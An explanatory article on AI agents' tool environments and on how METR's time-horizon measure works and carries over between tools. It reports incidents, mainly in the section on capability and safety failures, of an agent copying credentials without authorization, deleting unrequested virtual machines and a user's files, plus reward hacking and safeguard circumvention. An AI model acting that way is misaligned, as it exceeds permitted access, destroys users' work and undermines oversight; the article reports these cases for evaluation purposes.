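# How AI Agent Failures Change When Their Tools Change

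## Agents, tools and kinds of failure

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose an action, see the result and choose again. The agent acts through tools. A tool, such as a web search, a calendar lookup or a command line, is a function outside the model that the agent can call to read, compute or change something. The software around the model, called the scaffold, provides the tools, passes back the results, and manages memory and limits. Without tools, a language model can only write text. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model then lists the steps of a task, the user carries them out one by one, and the model has to guess at whatever it cannot see.

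Developers often change an agent's tools without changing its model. The change can make new tasks possible, introduce new kinds of error, or make a previously harmless habit of the model harmful. This section defines the terms needed to tell these effects apart, starting with the agent's loop.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent that runs on the user's own computer. Suppose the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The scaffold puts this request at the end of a long prompt, after general instructions, a list of tools, a message about permissions, and a short note on the current folder and command shell. Each entry in the tool list has the tool's name, a plain-language description and the parameters it accepts.

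The model's reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, it is a call to the shell tool that specifies a folder to work in and a command that prints the README. The call is only structured text naming a tool and its arguments, and nothing happens on the computer until the scaffold runs the command. The scaffold then appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The contents of the README are now in the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once, and its next reply may be a call that edits the file.

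The loop stops when the model replies with a message and no tool call. Bolin counts everything from the user's request to that message as one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. If the conversation grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

The final message may be the least important product of a turn, since the files that the agent wrote or edited along the way stay changed. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agent uses each tool's output to refine its plan, so a misleading result early on can shape every later call.

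### The four parts of a tool environment

An agent's tool environment consists of the available tools, their descriptions and permissions, and the data and systems they can access. A developer can change any of these without changing the others.

*AT-AT* (2026), which tests a method for improving an agent's tools automatically from records of its past runs, shows the effect of changing the list of tools. In one customer-service task, the agent had to switch on roaming for a phone line. The existing lookup returned three lines for the customer without indicating the relevant one, so the agent asked the user, then checked two lines in turn. With a new tool that finds a line by its phone number, the agent went straight to the right one. It completed the task both ways, so in this case the new tool changed only the steps it took. For practical purposes, rewriting a tool's code under the same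 name also puts a new tool on the list. In an airline task, the method rewrote an existing tool to return a comparison of timestamps on which a refund depended, and the agent's response changed.

Editing tool descriptions alone also helps, but the gains are smaller. *AT-AT* attributes this to the fact that an edit can change how an agent interprets a tool but cannot supply a lookup that does not exist. Wording still matters when several tools could do the job. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested tool descriptions rewritten in a formal or casual tone with the same information, then compared edited versions against each other. The rewording alone changed how often models used a tool.

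A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, on what a tool call may do. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, which limits file and network access. The user can change those limits in the middle of a conversation. Codex then adds a message to the prompt to tell the model the new rules, which the sandbox enforces. The sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin points out, so one agent can have both tightly restricted and unrestricted tools.

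The last part is the data and systems that the tools can reach. The same shell, with the same permissions, may give access to an empty test folder or a company's live database. OpenAI deliberately varies this part in a test reported in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models whose largest member is GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers plant a user's edits and data in the workspace, and the agent must finish its task without overwriting them.

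Real upgrades rarely fall into just one of these categories. A new tool comes with its own description and permissions, and usually with access to data that the agent could not reach before. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show which part made the difference.

### Tools that arrive while the agent is running

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The supplier of a service, such as a calendar or a database, writes an MCP server, which any agent whose scaffold includes an MCP client can then use. The client retrieves the names, descriptions and accepted inputs of the server's tools and makes them available to the model. When the model calls a tool, the client forwards the call to the server and returns the result. The project's main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a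 billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An agent's list of tools need not stay fixed. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's tools may change over time and may depend on the caller's authorization, so a user with wider rights can see more of them. A server can notify clients of a change, and a client that gets the notice asks for the list again. In an example from the protocol's Python documentation, a server offers a tool that switches on reporting. When a client calls it, the server adds a second tool, for sprint reports, and sends out the notice. An agent connected to that server can therefore gain a new tool during a conversation through its own call.

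The specification recommends, without requiring, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

A new tool does not always reach the model. Clients receive notices of tool changes only if they opt in, and some ignore them. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum for the code editor Cursor, one participant describes servers that show only a login tool until the user signs in. If the client ignores the notice sent after login, the user has to restart the session to get the other tools. Updating the tool list can also raise costs. Codex's tool definitions sit near the start of the prompt, so changing them prevents the provider from reusing earlier computation. An agent may therefore be unable to use a new tool until some time after the supplier releases it.

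### What a model can do, and what it can do with these tools

A model that has no browser differs from a model that could not use one even if it had one. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues developed terms for this difference in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. The central term is "available affordances", meaning the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. Internet access is an affordance even if the system never uses it. The paper also distinguishes three senses of capability.

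- Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage keeps its absolute capability to chat, although nobody can talk to it.
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours that it could exhibit right now, with its current affordances and in its current surroundings. Without an internet connection, web browsing is not among them, however well the system could browse.
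- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances that it could eventually obtain from its current position. The paper's example is GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers but, with a web browser, could find a calculator page.

Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Giving an agent more affordances enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but leaves the absolute set unchanged. In the MCP example, producing a sprint report was a reachable capability before the agent switched reporting on, and it became a contextual one afterwards.

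A system's capabilities are also distinct from its propensities, the word Sharkey and colleagues use for tendencies to express one behaviour over another. GPT-3.5 had a propensity to refuse requests for harmful content, but users who got around its safeguards showed that it was capable of producing such content.

Every test supplies a particular set of tools, so it measures contextual capability in the test environment. Nobody can measure absolute capability directly, because that would require testing the agent with every possible set of tools. A time horizon also applies to a model with particular tools. It is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate.

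The claim that absolute capabilities stay constant needs a qualification for agents like Codex. Sharkey and colleagues treat prompts as part of the AI system, and they warn that putting documentation for attack software in a system prompt might give the system offensive abilities that the bare model lacks. A tool's description is also text in the prompt, so adding a tool changes the system itself as well as giving it a new affordance. That change is probably small when the description is one line, but it may not be when the description is a long manual.

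Other writers define these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) defines "capabilities" as the actions that an agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has, which is close to the contextual sense, and counts the tools themselves as affordances. Sharkey and colleagues include guardrails among the things that determine a system's affordances. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat permissions separately, as the authorizations a system has to use its affordances. That separation suits agents well because an administrator can tighten a permission, such as a rule that the agent may write only to colleagues, without changing the affordance, in this case the connection to a mail server.

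### Capability failures and safety failures

A capability failure occurs when an agent tries and fails to do what the user asked. A safety failure occurs when an agent does, or tries to do, something harmful or forbidden, whether or not it completes the task. OpenAI's system card describes a safety failure that occurred while GPT-5.6 Sol was pursuing the user's goal. The user had asked it to keep a remote job running, but the job could not read its cloud files. The model searched hidden credential stores on the local machine and copied access tokens to the remote one, which the user had not authorized, and then relaunched the job.

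Some tests score avoiding damage separately from completing the task. OpenAI's overwriting test gives one score for avoiding damage and another for doing both. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the first and matched it on the second.

The categories are harder to apply when an agent deletes the wrong folder while tidying a disk. OpenAI had warned in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask dangerous deletion commands. In July 2026 users reported that GPT-5.6 had erased their files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, as explaining that in the most common case the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by "an honest mistake". That sounds like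 a lack of skill, but eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* includes a more troubling account from the developer Joey Kudish, who said that the model had finished the task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested. A wrong or incomplete path went to a subagent, a helper agent working on part of the job, which started deleting files from his home folder.

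Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, offer a way to sort such cases by root cause rather than surface behaviour. They call a failure tool misuse when the goal is benign and the error enters as the agent turns that goal into a concrete tool call, and goal misalignment when the agent pursues its objective in a way that violates constraints the user left implicit. By these definitions, the wrong path is tool misuse, while the unrequested cleanup leans towards goal misalignment. Under either label, the deletion was a safety failure because it did harm, and a capability failure helped cause it.

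The system card describes another case, in which a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them under the names given, so it chose three others without asking and ran the cleanup on them, possibly destroying unsaved work. Greater skill with file paths would have saved Kudish's files but not protected these virtual machines, because the model went ahead after failing to find the ones the user had named.

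Permissions matter in these cases too. According to Sottiaux, the home-folder deletions mostly happened with full access switched on and no sandbox or automatic review. A sandbox could plausibly turn the same mistake into a harmless error message. But the evidence is a handful of incident reports, and nobody has published how often the model issued the same command and a sandbox blocked it.

### An office assistant in four steps

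For example, an office assistant might run on a single, unchanging model while its owner adds tools one at a time. Its contextual capabilities grow with each tool, and some hazards appear only when certain tools are combined.

1. Reading email: the assistant can find messages, summarise them and answer the owner's questions about them.
2. Web browsing: it can also look up public information and open the pages to which messages link.
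3. Sending email: it can also reply to people and write to new ones in the owner's name.
4. A shell: it can also run programs on the owner's computer and create, change or delete files there.

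## What a time horizon measures and how precisely

The time horizon is a widely quoted measure of an agent's ability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks.

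### From timed experts to a curve

The method starts with a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions, such as "implement this function" or "train this classifier", and a program that scores the result. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's public data.

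METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and affordances as the agents. A task typically gets about four human attempts, and its official length is the geometric mean of the successful ones. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (an ordinary average would give two and a half). Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

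METR's staff next build an agent by connecting the model to a scaffold that gives it tools. They try the agent on a small development set of tasks, choosing the scaffold and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. This work of getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program rather than doing the work, and change the score where necessary.

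Every run is now a success or a failure on a task of known length. METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, to these results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program finds the values of h and b that best match the agent's record, giving less weight to each task in a large family so that near-copies do not dominate the fit. Because the logarithms are base 2, task length is measured in doublings. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half.

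For example, if an agent has a two-hour horizon and b = 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by about 0.55.

| Time the task takes a human expert | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, which the formula gives when b times the number of doublings equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With b = 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings below two hours, or roughly 24 minutes. METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, are similar, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). These imply a b of about 0.56.

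### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon measure how hard the task is for a person, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, mainly because they take fewer steps. They often write working code in one go and have less to look up.

Tasks shorter than the time horizon may still be unsafe to hand over. In the worked example, the agent fails almost a quarter of half-hour tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. One of the method's main authors at METR points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to spot.

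Success also varies widely among tasks of the same length, which the curve doesn't show. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The fitted curve gives a success rate of between 44% and 58% on these tasks, which is accurate as an average but describes only the tasks with mixed results well.

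Nguyen and Fithian found the same clumping across 26 models. For 83% of model-task pairs, the repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the curve had given the true chance of success on each task and the runs had been independent. So running an agent again after a failure will help less often than a 50% success rate suggests. Much of what makes a task hard for a particular agent has little to do with how long the task takes a person.

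METR also times people who start with little or no background, as a new hire or a freelancer would, because its tasks are self-contained. Somebody who already knew the code could finish many of them sooner, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's normal work. It is also a poor guide to work outside software, where horizons can differ by orders of magnitude.

A set of separate short tasks does not count as one long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

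### Wide intervals at the top

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, about an elevenfold range. The METR author says they don't know whether the true figure is nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

The interval comes from bootstrapping. A program draws tasks at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. Models tend to fail on the same tasks, so a comparison between two of them is somewhat more precise than either estimate alone. Even so, the METR author thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the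 last.

Intervals used to extend by a factor of about two in each direction. They widened because the best models had begun to solve most of the suite. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the agent usually solves and a good number that it usually fails. When few of the harder tasks remain, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours.

Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise for a while. With the suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

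Saturation also makes the result depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. A month later METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on the existing trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

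### Why there is no 99% horizon

A user who wants a dependable agent cares more about the 80% or 99% horizon than the 50% one, but the data for those higher thresholds are weaker. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its upper part cannot change without its lower part. Suppose the agent in the worked example improves only on long tasks, and the new fit has a 50% horizon of three hours and b = 0.4. Its predicted success on eight-hour tasks rises from 23% to 36%, but its 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to 16, although it has become no worse at anything. The METR author acknowledges this flaw and describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought". A more flexible curve would fix the problem, but METR had too few tasks to fit one well. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique, says the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

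For an agent with a two-hour horizon and b = 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. But that number comes from extending the curve, with hardly any observed failures to support it. The METR author estimates that a real measurement would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken or unfairly scored, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to a few bad tasks, which is a good reason for METR to use it as its main measure.

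### Errors in the human times

Bootstrapping leaves out a large source of error because METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from two or three people or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November, includes that uncertainty in its final results.

Random error widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but systematic error matters more. If METR's whole group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals vary in speed, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.5, the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes could become about 2 hours or about 11 hours.

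Excluding people's failed attempts is a likely source of such a bias. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when an engineer gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's published figures may be too low in this respect.

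The growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon. In every version of the reanalysis, the doubling time (how long the best models' horizons take to double) changed by less than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's does not change. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, it would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about five months.

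An error that grows with task length would distort the growth trend. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they should. Recent models' horizons would then be too short compared with those of older models, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

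The long tasks also have the fewest real timings. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that last eight hours or more. The METR author replies that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the long-run doubling time. That is convincing for the trend since 2019 but less so for the apparent acceleration in 2025, which depends heavily on the long tasks. The author repeats a colleague's warning on this point.

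A tenfold increase in horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for a model by the same amount, and estimated the relation from the data. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, each doubling adds about the same difficulty, so the correction matters mostly for older models.

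### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR's original analysis found that horizons had doubled every six to seven months since 2019. A trend line through the Time Horizon 1.1 results gives a doubling time of about four months. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which would take about 15 months at the faster rate and more than two years at a seven-month rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth models that matched the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

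On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update based on a harder set of tasks, TH2. In the rest of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and that some are more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that called for judgment.

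Longer tasks give METR the agent failures that the old suite lacked, but they also make human completion times harder to measure, because timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks is slow and expensive. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, saw no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising in a straight line beyond the roughly 30 hours that the old tasks covered. If difficulty barely rises over some range of longer tasks, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest gain in ability could look like a huge jump in horizon.

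The definition itself becomes less clear at that length. Most human work that lasts for months involves other people, whereas the tasks METR had used until then were self-contained and involved no exchange with a human. The METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could stand in for a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's method could not settle this question.

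## Why a time horizon does not carry over to other tools

METR measures each horizon with one scaffold, one set of tools and one collection of tasks. A company that connects the same model to a web browser or a billing system cannot assume that the number still applies. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A horizon describes a model working with particular tools on particular tasks.
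2. The time a task takes people predicts an agent's success only if the agent's obstacles grow along with that time.
3. A missing or awkward tool is an obstacle that has little to do with how long the task takes people.
4. An agent's horizon in one tool environment may therefore be wrong for another.

We can conclude only that the time horizon may change when the tools do. How much it changes in practice has to be measured, and METR has published some of the best evidence on both sides.

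### What goes into the number

Tools affect both halves of the measurement. On the agent's side, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the horizon, lists better tool use among the main causes of the growth in horizons, along with better reasoning and greater reliability. The trend therefore partly reflects skill with the kind of tools that METR supplies.

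The human experts METR times generally have the same tools as the agents, so changing the tools would change their times too. Suppose a graphical spreadsheet program lets people finish a two-hour job in 20 minutes, while the agent ignores it and keeps writing scripts as successfully as before. The job would then count as a 20-minute task. If this happened across the task suite, the agent's time horizon would fall even though the agent had not gotten worse.

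A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR remeasured several models on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, the horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. METR had also switched to new software for running the tests, but that explained only a small share of the changes. Changes of this size are roughly within METR's error bars, but the error bars do not account for a move to a different kind of work.

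A model's time horizon depends on what it may use, even when its tools stay the same. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of an OpenAI model without its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. By contrast, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update credits recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, with tasks that take a person about a working week. The two figures come from different task suites, so their ratio does not cleanly measure what written reasoning adds.

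### When human time predicts difficulty

Long tasks tend to have more steps, and an agent can fail at each one. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 35-step task about half the time and a 70-step task about a quarter of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests this may be why the time a task takes a human predicts an agent's success well in some kinds of work, such as competitive programming.

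METR's study reused published results from existing benchmarks, and on some of them the length of a task was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. In one test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR then ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from another video benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. The length of the relevant part hardly affected the model's performance either. METR suspects that a question takes about the same number of steps to answer however long the video is.

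On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model would succeed. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and the METR author still does not know why it didn't predict success here.

Video length and price are stand-ins for human working time, which weakens both cases. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, allows a more direct check. Weaker models succeeded less often on questions that take people longer, but this relationship was weaker among the best models. METR treats a horizon as meaningless for a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by less than 1.28.

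A missing tool can make an agent's success rate the same for short and long tasks. An agent that needs a customer's record but has no access to the database will fail whether the job takes a person one minute or five hours.

An awkward tool can shorten an agent's time horizon much more on some tasks than on others. Suppose an agent clicks the right spot 95% of the time and cannot undo a wrong click. It will complete a 14-click web form, which takes a person about a minute, roughly half the time. On an hour-long mathematics problem that needs only one click to submit the answer, misclicks will reduce its successes by just 5%. The same agent could therefore have a time horizon of a minute on web forms and many hours on mathematics.

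### Computer use in 2025

In its study of different domains, METR found that time horizons as of March 2025 were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software and reasoning tasks. The figures came from two benchmarks. In OSWorld, the agent operates a desktop computer from images of the screen, and in WebArena, it uses websites and can read the structure of each page as text.

If an agent's time horizon were 40 to 100 times shorter for on-screen tasks than for software tasks, a four-hour software horizon would correspond to an on-screen horizon of only 2.4 to 6 minutes. The agent would have a 50% success rate on programming tasks that take an expert four hours and on on-screen tasks that take a person just a few minutes.

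Raw scores from the period also suggest very short horizons. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best AI systems then scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, while people completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. A system that fails more than half of these tasks has a 50% horizon of roughly two minutes at most.

Poor tools are one possible cause. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which a person with a mouse rarely makes. METR mentions this hypothesis but warns that it may not explain the poor results on WebArena, and the METR author later blamed poor perception, among other things. These explanations overlap, because an agent that misjudges where a button is will also miss it. An interface that let the agent press buttons by name would prevent those misses without improving the model's perception.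 The comparison cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the tasks differed as well as the tools.

The ratio is a rough estimate. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply there as on its own tasks. It took human times from the length of recorded demonstrations, and agent scores from a public leaderboard where developers had used various scaffolds. These choices could easily shift the result by a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of 40.

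The ratio is also old. METR found that computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others and were around two years behind. If they went on doubling every four months, they would have grown 32-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, from two minutes to about an hour. OSWorld's tasks would then be far too short to measure them. The METR author was still quoting the 40-to-100 range in January 2026, and gave a more extreme example from the physical world, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee. The 2025 figures show how far apart two horizons can be, but they can't be used to convert one horizon into another for current models.

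### Swapping one coding scaffold for another

A test of four scaffolds is the best evidence that time horizons can carry over to other tools. Many programmers suspected that METR was underrating models by running them in its own plain software instead of commercial products such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. METR (2026) tested this in February by remeasuring Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

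METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, is little more than the basic agent loop. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one subagent gives advice before each action, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex resembles ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a simple loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search code or plan. Both commercial products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list, and each developer tuned its product for its own models.

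Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the tasks, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it did slightly worse. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code, in case that scaffold needed more, but its time horizon barely changed.

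With so few long tasks, METR could have missed a moderate difference between the scaffolds. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version made for Codex, though the METR researcher who ran the comparison doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the horizon. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the match between model and scaffold may matter somewhat.

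Programmers may still be right to prefer the commercial products. A participant in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion of METR's methods, describes a general consensus that GPT models work better in Codex than elsewhere. People usually use Codex interactively and correct it as it works, whereas METR's tests have no user. In those tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, as if a user were present.

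The four scaffolds are very similar, which is the main limitation for the argument about tools. All of them let the model write and run code. Switching between them changes how the model plans, how it edits files and what instructions it gets, but does not give it access to a new system. METR's tasks are also self-contained software problems that an agent can solve by writing and running code, so an extra tool would help little. Giving an agent its first access to a desktop, a mailbox or a payment system is a much bigger change. METR's result is good evidence that horizons carry over between competent coding scaffolds, and it weakens any claim that every change of tools matters, but it is not evidence about new kinds of access.

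### Messy tasks and judgment

New tools often bring new kinds of work. An agent with a code editor mostly does work that a program can check. Once it can send email, its success may depend on whether a customer finds the reply helpful. METR's original paper reported much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

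Training is a likely reason. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is adjusted to favor whatever scored well. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The METR author notes that any task with automatic scoring can also be used for training. This makes it hard to build a benchmark from such tasks that does not overestimate how well agents will do on ordinary work.

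METR's November 2026 update tested judgment more directly. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results. METR chose these tasks because they bear on automating AI research, so they are a narrow sample of work that needs judgment. Still, the same generation of models could complete week-long tasks with checkable answers.

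More tools would probably not have made the rejected evaluations acceptable. So a time horizon can fail to carry over to new work even when the agent has every tool it needs. This makes the effect of tools harder to isolate in workplace data.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how their own agents perform for their researchers. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would have needed and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. METR's agents get no such help, so some of OpenAI's successes would have been failures under METR's rules.

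In November the company published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates for work that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Researchers may also have learned what to delegate. If success falls steadily with task length, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours. That is less than a tenth of the one-working-week horizon that Faisal reports from METR's new suite.

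Results also differed by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An average over all tasks would describe neither kind of work well.

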